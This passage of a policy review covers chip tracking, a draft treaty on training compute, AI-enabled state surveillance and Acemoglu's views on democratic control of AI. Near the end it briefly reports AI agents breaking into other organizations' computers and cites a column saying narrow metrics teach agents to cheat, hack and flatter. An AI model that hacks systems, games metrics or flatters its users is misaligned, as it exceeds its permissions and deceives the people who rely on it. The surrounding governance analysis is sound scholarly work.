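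*5G CATS* (2026) points out that existing location checks only produce a report, which someone else must act on. Some designers want chips to respond automatically. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that would disable their main functions after crossing a forbidden border. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working. Whoever issued the certificates could shut down a political opponent's data centre as well as a smuggler's.

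The United States may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism on exported AI chips so that officials could tell if someone had diverted them. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's claim that Nvidia, a member of that association, privately told him it could comply. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department settle for "periodic" inspections, which might give owners time to move chips. The department would also have a year to impose any requirement.

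On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century. By then, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to track their chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

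Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can watch the data centres. The draft treaty would require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find an undeclared data centre with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

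Inspectors would also want to know what the chips were doing. Training a new model requires much faster connections between chips than running an old one, so slow connections can rule out training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The six are largely independent, so a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. Their plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it spares small users from inspection but gives no protection against a dangerous small project.

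### Training runs and rented chips

The draft treaty limits training runs by their number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than developers used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to hand over their code and training data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

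These rules address loss of control and races, and they would put only the training teams under direct observation. But training data can contain medical records, bank details and other information about people who have never used the model. Scher and colleagues would log inspectors' access to this data and forbid them to take any of it away.

Limits on new training also don't stop people from using models they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. The treaty would restrict further training of these models, but Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not prevent their use.

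In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes capping the compute used to run models as well as to train them, so that no system could run too fast for people to supervise. He would enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even if no one is monitoring them, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a billion people.

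Developers can also rent chips, as some Chinese companies do in overseas data centres. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the US Commerce Department regulate this practice. A cloud company could check who its customers are and whether the work they describe fits their business, and auditors could review how much computing power each customer received. These checks could reveal a foreign rival's project or a small group preparing an attack, but they could miss a customer who used front companies or split the work among several providers.

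The number of people affected would depend on how many chips a customer could rent before the rule applied. A rule for customers who rent thousands of chips would mostly affect large companies. If it covered anyone who rents a single chip, it could reach much of the population with some technical knowledge of AI, a group that Scher and colleagues put in the millions or tens of millions.

### Developers, users and researchers

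The European Union already has legal powers to examine developers' safety practices. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for such risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and fining developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 also concerns the duties of developers rather than users.

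Inspecting AI developers can help with misuse, races and loss of control while subjecting few people to monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But inspectors would miss secret projects, and they might not recognize a danger in the projects they inspect. Nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the treaty uses compute as a substitute for capability.

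Reading users' requests exposes far more people. Hundreds of millions of people use popular chatbots, and some discuss their health, marriages or politics with them. Many AI companies already monitor requests, for example to find people trying to make biological weapons. Monitoring requests is the most direct way to detect misuse of a company's own model, but a company cannot see what someone does with an open model on a private computer.

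Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive and think it could become less reliable as models improve. They use this to argue for halting development early. If a model is dangerous simply to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive measures. Strict control of a few data centres now might therefore spare governments from having to watch millions of users later. This is a good argument if the halt comes before such a model exists, but after that governments may need both kinds of control.

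The draft treaty also covers researchers, because better algorithms could make a limit on compute ineffective. Governments would track where people with relevant experience worked, American and Chinese officials would interview some of them, and auditors would be stationed inside high-risk organizations. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, is a mild precedent. The treaty would go further by banning people from publishing or teaching prohibited research.

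Perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building the most advanced models, while about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. Monitoring either group would cover far fewer people than monitoring chatbot users, but the state would know much more about each person. It could still miss a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers. Acemoglu and Robinson would also worry about monitoring these researchers because they are the people best able to tell the public whether the government is exaggerating the danger. The treaty partly addresses this by promising protection and asylum to whistleblowers who report treaty violations or activities that risk human extinction, but it offers neither to a researcher who says only that the restrictions are unnecessary.

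Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it may leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison may favour the treaty, but it doesn't show that anyone could restrain the treaty's authorities. The council would start with two governments, either of which could veto a change. Acemoglu and Robinson regard one of them as despotic. Barnett and Scher themselves call centralized control of compute a "major risk of authoritarian control".

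None of these proposals includes surveillance of the general population. Governments would have a reason to consider it only if people could build or run a catastrophic system on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say doing so is certainly not "morally desirable". Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would avoid the technical difficulty by filming people at their keyboards, but it would put everyone on Earth under surveillance to find a few people misusing AI.

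### Why monitoring might have to spread

Even if governments began by monitoring the largest data centres, they might later have to monitor smaller ones too. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The requirement can also drop suddenly, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

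If the yearly gain is g, the compute needed after t years is:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now / gᵗ

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The table shows how much compute the training would take in later years if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year, and how many H100 chips could finish it in 100 days. The chip counts follow from Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP.

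| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold gain | H100 chips, threefold gain | FLOP needed, sixfold gain | H100 chips, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,700 | 10²⁶ | 11,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 48 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2 |

Today the developer would need a data centre that intelligence agencies could probably find. After five years of threefold annual gains, the developer would need 48 chips, which would cost about $1.5 million at 2025 prices. The treaty would still require their owner to declare them, but inspectors would have trouble finding undeclared chips. After five years of sixfold annual gains, the developer would need two chips costing about $60,000, and the treaty would let anyone keep them unmonitored.

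The treaty's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop covering this capability after about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one. The technical body could then lower the limit. In an urgent case, the draft lets its director do this immediately, but the council would have to approve the change within thirty days. Each reduction might be reasonable, but after enough of them inspectors would be visiting small businesses and hobbyists. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Monitoring thousands of researchers is intrusive, but it might keep the compute needed for this capability high enough that inspectors wouldn't have to monitor millions of computer owners.

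Capabilities can spread even faster when developers release their models openly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If training efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed to train a model would fall by only about 30 per cent in that time. Most people would therefore get a new capability by downloading an open model, long before they could afford to train their own. Once they had the model, they could usually remove its safeguards.

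Aguirre would deal with this by restricting what developers may release. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he compares these restrictions to those on the details of nuclear weapons. They would again put the burden on a few companies instead of the public. But open models let people use AI without a company or an official reading their requests, and they may help citizens keep up with a state that also uses AI. Aguirre acknowledges the tension, though he doubts that open models would disperse power much. He notes that open operating systems have existed for decades, yet Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate.

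### Why most people might never need watching

The most dangerous capabilities may stay with the leading developers, because some dangers depend on being ahead of everyone else. An AI system that could get past every defence this year might be fairly harmless in five years, when defenders have much better systems of their own. In that case, governments would need to watch the newest models closely but could largely ignore older, widely available ones.

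Efficiency gains may also slow down, or stay out of most people's reach. Barnett and Scher suggest several reasons this could happen during a long halt: new ideas may become harder to find, years of private research may leave public knowledge further behind, and people working outside the law may lack the resources they need. If Barnett and Scher are right, monitoring could remain limited to a handful of companies, several thousand researchers, and data centres large enough to be detected by their buildings and electricity use.

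The case for watching only the leading developers is strongest for loss of control and for races, where the danger comes mainly from the most capable systems. It is weaker for misuse, because a model that can guide someone through making a lethal virus remains just as useful for that after better models appear. If open models reach the same level four months later, defenders may have time to repair some vulnerable software, but probably not to develop a vaccine and deliver it to everyone.

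Even then, a government might not have to read everybody's requests. Someone who gets instructions for a virus from an AI model still has to make the virus, so officials could instead watch the companies that synthesize DNA, as Bostrom suggests. That would work as long as people had to buy DNA from those companies.

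## How AI surveillance could end society's check on the state

If DNA suppliers could no longer stop people from engineering a pandemic, a government might want to watch everyone able to start one. AI would have to do most of the watching, because no government could employ enough people. Acemoglu and Robinson hold that liberty lasts only while society's power keeps up with the state's, and cheap surveillance would make it harder for society to keep up. AI that replaces police, clerks and workers could do more lasting damage, because rulers would then depend less on people's cooperation.

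### Watching becomes cheap

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people. This was still far too few to watch everyone. Watching one person around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, so all 91,000 staff, doing nothing else, could have watched fewer than 22,000 people.

A government that relies on human watchers has to choose whom to watch, and most people are safe because they are not interesting enough. AI could remove this limit. Even at $5 an hour, human watchers would cost about $44,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. Bostrom supposes that his High-tech Panopticon would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1/300 as much.

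Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect cheaper monitoring to cover more of life and make enforcement stricter. They worry about "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes even trivial offences. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and police officers can choose to ignore it. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and the American road-safety regulator recalled the software in 2022. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, since strict enforcement would expose bad laws and might lead legislatures to fix them. But nearly everyone breaks some minor rule, so an official who could see every offence would have a lawful reason to punish almost any critic.

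Hammond had already argued in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, that the cost of monitoring affects the size of a state. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, and the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor their agents. But those agents were the state's own employees, and monitoring them need not threaten anyone's liberty.

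### Finding organizers early

People who want to restrain a government have to find one another first. Suppose 20 people start a movement, and the police will uncover the whole group if they spot any one member. If the police have a 1 per cent chance of spotting each person independently, the group has an 82 per cent chance of staying hidden. At 10 per cent, its chance of staying hidden falls to 12 per cent.

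A lone plotter would still have a 90 per cent chance of escaping the better of these two police forces. Surveillance therefore becomes dangerous to political movements long before it is reliable enough for Bostrom's purpose. A system that could stop 9,999 lone plotters in 10,000 could find almost any group that officials chose to look for. Organizers in a free country seldom need to hide, but they would need to if their government turned against them.

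The best evidence that AI can help a government suppress unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It compared these with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies. One contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

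Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether it prevents further unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually favoured unrest led to less of it where the police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

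The design is careful, but it can't show whether police stopped organizers early or cameras frightened people into staying home. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. In a democracy, voters, courts and newspapers could punish officials for using cameras against protesters. The study is therefore good evidence of how the technology can help a government that wants to suppress protest, but not of how often a democratic government would want to.

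The purchases also helped improve the technology. Within two years of winning their first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, including programs for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites another study by the same researchers, which found that China exports surveillance AI to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

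### People censor themselves

Surveillance can also weaken society without any arrests, if it makes people afraid to read or say things that might look suspicious. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the scale of its internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures. Views fell by about a fifth, and the longer-term trend changed too.

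Penney's study is directly relevant to democracies, because many readers of the English Wikipedia live in one, where reading an encyclopedia is legal. But the disclosures may not explain the whole fall, because the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier had probably sent extra readers to some of these articles. Penney also measured only reading, so his results do not show that people voted, protested or organized less. Still, if people avoid reading about terrorism, they will find it harder to judge whether their government is exaggerating the threat.

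Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied the lasting effects of Stasi surveillance. The density of informers depended partly on which administrative district a county belonged to, so they compared counties on either side of district borders. After German reunification, people in counties where the Stasi had used more informers trusted one another and public institutions less, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed.

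This kind of distrust makes it harder to organize, because few people will start a movement with neighbours they suspect. In the earlier illustration of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, society gave up sooner when organizing was harder.

AI surveillance might damage trust between neighbours less than the Stasi's informers did. Those informers included people's colleagues and friends, whereas a camera gives people no reason to suspect their neighbours. East Germans also had good reason to fear what the state would do with the information. Surveillance in a democracy with strong legal protections might cause much less distrust, though the German results can't show how much less.

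### Fewer people who can refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed police and soldiers waiting nearby let them pass. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government still needed people who were willing to shoot. An AI police force, which Bostrom discusses in a note to his paper, could remove that need.

So far the evidence for such a change is modest. Beraja and colleagues report that Chinese police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and that a larger share of their jobs were skilled desk jobs. Those officers could still refuse an order, but there would be fewer of them.

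Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI and robots to eventually replace people throughout the economy, the armed forces and the bureaucracy. They also expect robots to come later than AI that does office work. If so, rulers could replace many of their clerks while still needing human police to make arrests.

Replacing clerks with AI would also weaken society's check on the state, because people inside an agency can slow down an order they think is wrong or tell the public about it. Americans learned of the bulk collection of their phone records from Edward Snowden, who was working for the agency that collected them. An agency run mostly by AI would employ fewer people who could resist or expose such orders. Developers might train AI officials to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controlled the system could retrain them to obey.

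### Less dependence on taxed labour

Most governments also need people to work and pay taxes. Carvalho, drawing on earlier work by Acemoglu and Robinson, notes that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states to prevent riots and strikes. Strikes threaten owners only if they need the workers. If AI could do the work, Carvalho argues, elites would have little reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help, and AI companies might gain a say over public spending in return for covering the shortfall. He presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

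Drago and Laine compare a state funded by AI with one funded by oil. They cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were poor countries that came to have similar resource wealth per person, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

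Resource wealth therefore does not determine how rulers treat their people. Eibl and Hertog think this depends largely on what rulers believe they must do to stay in power. If they are right, AI surveillance would make the loss of taxed labour more dangerous, because a ruler with little to fear from unrest would have less reason to be as generous as Oman's.

Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and is still a democracy, but its government also needs Norwegians to staff it and to pay other taxes. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of revenue that governments raise from companies. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that share averaged 11.5 per cent in 2022, so these governments still depended heavily on people who work and spend.

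### What well-meant monitoring would supply

A worldwide system like Bostrom's Panopticon would make it cheap to watch people and easy to find organizers, even if its builders only wanted to prevent mass murder. People would probably also censor themselves, since they could not know what the software would flag as suspicious.

Such a system might also reduce the number of people who could refuse orders. Its designers would worry that an officer might ignore an alert and let a pathogen escape, so they could sensibly let software send out drones without anyone's approval. But then no officer would be in a position to refuse to send drones after protesters.

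Rulers would become less dependent on taxed labour through the use of AI in the wider economy, not through monitoring alone. This could happen even in a country that monitored nobody.

Watching chips and data centres would weaken society far less than watching people would. If it helped enforce a halt like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, it could even protect society for a time by delaying the AI that might replace soldiers, officials and workers. But governments that controlled compute could deny it to their opponents.

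Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* includes two scenarios in which well-meant surveillance could go wrong: "mission creep" into other uses, and a temporary surveillance state that never ends.

### The despotic and absent exits

Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a free country out of the corridor by making the state either too strong or too weak. They trace AGI's effects on individual officials, whole agencies and democratic politics.

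An AI official could handle more cases at lower cost, and perhaps more fairly. For example, a simple automated system at the US tax agency starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are easy to process. This has led to a high audit rate among Black single mothers. A more capable system could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But people may not be able to find out why an AI official made a decision, and nobody can punish it as they would a person. If many agencies used the same model, it could make the same harmful mistake in all of them.

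In many agencies, officials still deal with people one at a time and use their own judgement. In what Bullock and colleagues call a "system-level" bureaucracy, software makes most of the decisions and few such officials remain. Advanced AI could turn an entire agency into one system that copies itself as the work requires. Bullock and colleagues warn that a very small number of people would control this system unless someone deliberately spread control more widely, and they consider such concentrated control incompatible with a free society. An agency could instead keep separate offices and fill them with AI agents, but this would preserve the division of power only if different people controlled the agents.

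Democracies might use "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could state their opinions or even vote for them. Bullock and colleagues imagine a twin that represents its owner correctly 99 per cent of the time, which would let people take part in decisions they have no time to study. But if the 1 per cent of votes that were wrong all favoured the same side, the margin would shift by 2 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Anyone who could tamper with the twins could cause such a shift deliberately. People who left politics to their twins might also lose the habit of organizing, which they would need if the twins stopped representing them.

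The absent exit becomes more likely if people and companies adopt AI faster than governments do. Officials might then lose track of what people are doing. AI could help people set up complicated finances, hidden communications and false identities, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than officials could examine.

Agencies may also act too slowly on AI's results. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model flagged companies as fake and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The tax department still acted slowly and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for following up. Meanwhile, hostile groups could use AI to disrupt elections or coordinate an insurgency, and people might lose faith in a state that could not stop them.

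In his own essays, Hammond predicts that slow governments will lose ground by default, partly because constitutional rights bind governments more tightly than companies. He imagines an almost infallible lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would let an American suspect refuse it, but an employer could use it secretly on a recording of an employee's face. Hammond therefore expects the most extreme monitoring to move into private hands.

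In the third of the Foundation for American Innovation essays, Hammond describes what might follow if the US government barely changed. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from workers to owners and AI accountants complicate everyone's returns. Regulators can't keep up, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones and face-recognizing cameras. After 2040, many cities have become company towns with checkpoints, and roving militias threaten people outside them. He calls such forecasts informed speculation, and his timetable is best read that way.

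The scenario still shows that a weak state does not guarantee privacy. A resident whose landlord recorded everything might be able to move, but would have little say over how the landlord used the recordings. A weak state would also struggle to stop anyone planning a catastrophe.

Hammond adds that governments will be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion" once they realize AI threatens their sovereignty. A country might therefore drift towards an absent Leviathan for years and then quickly turn to a despotic one, especially after a disaster that its weak government failed to prevent.

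### How AI could strengthen society

AI could also help people keep their government under control. Beraja and colleagues, for example, documented police purchases across China from outside the government, using public contracts and a database that relies on machine learning to find protests in news reports. Journalists could use similar methods to search records that would take a newsroom years to read.

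Cheap legal help from AI could let more people take officials to court. But Hammond expects AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts and push disputes into private arbitration. Judges would need more resources, or their own AI, for ordinary people to benefit.

AI could also make it easier for people to organize. Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce the effort of gathering information, negotiating and keeping agreements, which make up much of the work of running a movement. The internet similarly helped protesters in the Arab Spring. But Hammond notes that China's leaders studied those revolts closely and increased their surveillance of the internet.

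A country can stay in the corridor even if society gains less than the state does, as in the earlier illustration. If AI helps both governments and citizens, a free country with strong institutions might well remain free.

These gains would be much smaller if the government could see how people used AI, because an AI assistant is little help to a campaign whose plans the police can read.

### What would make the change irreversible

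East Germany's rulers lost power despite the Stasi's surveillance. Many people left through Hungary, Soviet troops did not intervene, and the security forces in Leipzig did not shoot. This suggests that a society can recover from intense surveillance and self-censorship as long as its rulers still need people who can refuse to cooperate, although the distrust that surveillance creates may last much longer.

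Recovery would be much harder if AI did the surveillance and enforcement and also produced most of the state's income. Citizens could still refuse to work or pay taxes, but their refusal would hardly matter to their rulers. Neither citizens nor officials could organize in secret to remove a despot. A ruler's death might change little if a successor took over the same AI systems.

Even then, the state would need some people to maintain its computers, power stations and chip factories. These workers might be able to force concessions by stopping work. But the rulers would depend on thousands of people instead of millions, and could more easily pay them well and watch them closely.

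Martin considers permanent worldwide totalitarianism implausible, partly because totalitarian states have been rare. He thinks a moderate increase in authoritarianism is more likely and would probably not last. He says his ratings rest on intuition. History is also a weaker guide here than usual, because every past despot needed many people to obey.

A worldwide monitoring system would also remove a means of escape that helped bring down East Germany. East Germans could leave through Hungary because the Hungarian government had stopped blocking them at its border. If every country had to watch its people closely enough to stop a pathogen, a dissident who crossed a border would still be monitored.

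## Acemoglu on AI, surveillance and democratic control

Acemoglu agrees that AI can help despots stay in power, but he doesn't think it has to develop that way. He argues that mass surveillance and heavy automation result from powerful people's choices about which kinds of AI to build, and that other people can organize to change those choices. If he is right, a society that fears AI could try to change what its companies invent before it starts watching its citizens.

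### From jobs to surveillance

Acemoglu's essay *Harms of AI* (2021) is mostly about markets and work. He warns that unregulated AI could damage competition, privacy and the political discussion that democracy depends on, and could push down wages without making workers more productive. He admits that he has no conclusive evidence that these harms are imminent or large, but he wants people to understand them before they become hard or impossible to reverse. Bostrom gives much the same reason for thinking about dangerous inventions in advance.

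*Power and Progress* (2023), which Acemoglu wrote with the economist Simon Johnson, extends the argument over a thousand years of history. In *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (2022), the economist Maximilian Kasy summarizes Acemoglu's reasoning: technical progress creates winners and losers, and its direction depends on social decisions, so people need democratic control to spread the benefits broadly. Kasy agrees, and adds that the public should have a say in what goal an AI system pursues, who owns its data and who runs it.

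The third step doesn't follow from the first two alone, since a wise elite might also choose well. Acemoglu explains why he doubts this in his *Foreword* for the Atlantic Council (2024). He writes that a small group of political and economic leaders chose the technology and trade policies of recent decades and kept promising that everyone would gain, while the real incomes of less educated American households collapsed.

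Johnson, Acemoglu and Sylvia Barmack focus on surveillance in *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?*, an article excerpted by The Living Library. They call for international standards on AI surveillance. They don't expect authoritarian governments to cooperate, so they want democracies to prepare for "economic hardball", which presumably means using trade or investment as pressure.

According to the foreword, AI can push countries out of the corridor by helping governments suppress dissent and by making democracy less popular. Acemoglu and four colleagues found that living in a democracy makes people support it only if it delivers things like economic growth, peace, good public services and low inequality. If most of the gains from AI go to a small elite, fewer people may be willing to defend the institutions that restrain the state.

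This second danger may be slow to arrive. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg, in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), that liberal democracy could not survive if 50 to 70 per cent of people became jobless and hopeless. But he expects AI to replace only about 5 per cent of jobs in ten years and to add roughly 1.5 per cent to GDP, according to Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'* (2026). He calls the jobs figure "no more than a guesstimate". In his worst case, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*, American unemployment could triple if nobody acts, which would still leave it far below 50 per cent. On his numbers, surveillance looks like the nearer threat to democracy, because a government can use it while nearly everyone still has a job.

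Acemoglu also writes in the foreword that free people are more willing to let a state learn more about them when their institutions and their own organizations can stop an upstart politician from immediately misusing the information. A shackled state might therefore get more willing cooperation with monitoring than a despotic one. But he thinks trust is easier to destroy than to build, and he notes that several governments kept their pandemic controls after the pandemic had subsided. A government that exaggerated the danger from AI could lose the trust it would need when the danger was real.

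Acemoglu is fairly hopeful that countries can return to the corridor after leaving it, and he cites Germany after the Nazis. But foreign armies had to defeat the Nazis first, and no one could do that if every government in the world had become despotic.

Some of Acemoglu's claims may also fit the United States better than other countries. In *Acemoglu on AI, Democracy & Liberty*, the political scientist Ben Ansell accepts that AI may worsen polarization in the United States, but points out that polarization in legislatures depends largely on a country's electoral rules.

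### Who chooses the technology

In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu describes technological choice with what he calls a utility-technology possibilities frontier, the outer limit of what different groups in a society can have with the technology they already use and with others they could choose. Institutions, market structures, norms and ideologies influence where on the frontier a society ends up, and can also shift the frontier itself.

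Who holds power can affect which kind of AI an economy adopts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation would give owners 70 units of income and workers 30, while tools that make workers more skilled would give owners 55 and workers 50. The tools produce more in total, but if the owners decide alone, they will choose automation.

Now suppose the workers organize well enough to insist on 50 units under either technology. Redistribution is wasteful in this example, so the owners lose 2 units for every 1 the workers gain. With automation, the owners would have to give up 40 units to raise the workers' income from 30 to 50, leaving themselves only 30. With the tools they would keep 55, so they would now choose the tools. They would make the same choice if the workers could insist on anything above 37.5 units.

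Car factories offer some evidence that companies have such choices. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu says that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, which created many new tasks for workers. American carmakers did not do this. Buyers can influence AI too. The Chinese companies that won police contracts for facial recognition went on to write much more software.

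The example of owners and workers is less encouraging when applied to surveillance, because surveillance may leave citizens too weak to make demands of their government later. Acemoglu's lecture describes a similar trap, in which a favoured group uses its power to preserve the institutions that favour it and to gain more resources.

### What he would have governments and companies do

Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts the podcast, asked Acemoglu whether a regulator would have to approve every company's use of AI. Acemoglu said he had never argued for that. He wants "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that helps people do new or more sophisticated work. He thinks this has to start with a change in what technology companies aspire to build, with public policy in a supporting role.

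He makes the same case in a July 2026 essay in *The Humanist Review of AI*. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) reports his view that businesses plan for automation because they expect to be offered nothing else, while technology companies build automation tools because they expect businesses to want them. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, lists the policies he hopes would break this circle. The table adds proposals from his interviews and other articles, and in several rows the kind of measure suggests who would have to act.

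| Proposal | Who would carry it out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tax labour and capital at the same rate | Legislatures | Huxiu |
| Tax digital advertising, to weaken the largest companies' hold on the market | Legislatures | Huxiu |
| Subsidize projects that demonstrate pro-worker AI | Governments, with companies | Huxiu |
| Create markets in which experts can sell high-quality data | Governments, then companies and experts | Huxiu |
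| Use taxes and other policies to encourage companies to keep workers | Legislatures | NDTV Profit |
| Limit the dominance of big technology companies | Competition authorities and courts | Lichtenberg |
| Give workers a stronger voice | Legislatures, employers and workers' organizations | Lichtenberg |
| Regulate the algorithms that choose what people see on social media | Legislatures and regulators | Conversations with Tyler |
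| Agree on international standards for AI surveillance | Democratic governments acting together | The Living Library |
| Rebuild civil society around a firm commitment to free speech | Citizens' organizations | Atlantic Council |

Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack by *The Economist* but calls his proposals "all too vague". The criticism is fair of his ideas for giving workers a voice, but less so of the taxes. A more serious problem is that most of the proposals need a legislature willing to act against some of the richest companies in the world. By Acemoglu's own theory, legislatures will do that only if an organized public makes them, so the policies depend on the counter-power they are meant to support.

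The list also contains little about a democracy's own security agencies. The international standards might bind them, but the threat of economic hardball targets authoritarian governments. To limit surveillance at home, Acemoglu relies mainly on people's willingness to defend their liberty.

### Superintelligence or "distorted intelligence"

Acemoglu used to dismiss the idea that AI could threaten human survival. In a 2021 newspaper article, he told readers to stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence" and attend to the harm AI was already doing. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that short-term and long-term problems both matter and that people can take one seriously without belittling the other.

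Acemoglu has since moved some way towards Alexander on this point. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, he wrote a column titled *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), also published in The Korea Times as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). He distinguishes making AI serve society from "the more urgent challenge of preventing superintelligent rogue AI", and says that both certainly matter.

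He still doubts that the second danger is close. He sees no "compelling evidence that models will escape human control" if developers train and monitor them better. In his July essay he had also written that people should curb both extreme fear of AI and hype about it, because both mislead them about how to develop it. But he told Lichtenberg that anyone who still thinks AI merely parrots text must have their "head in the sand", and according to NDTV Profit he said he doesn't know what it will be capable of in 15 years.

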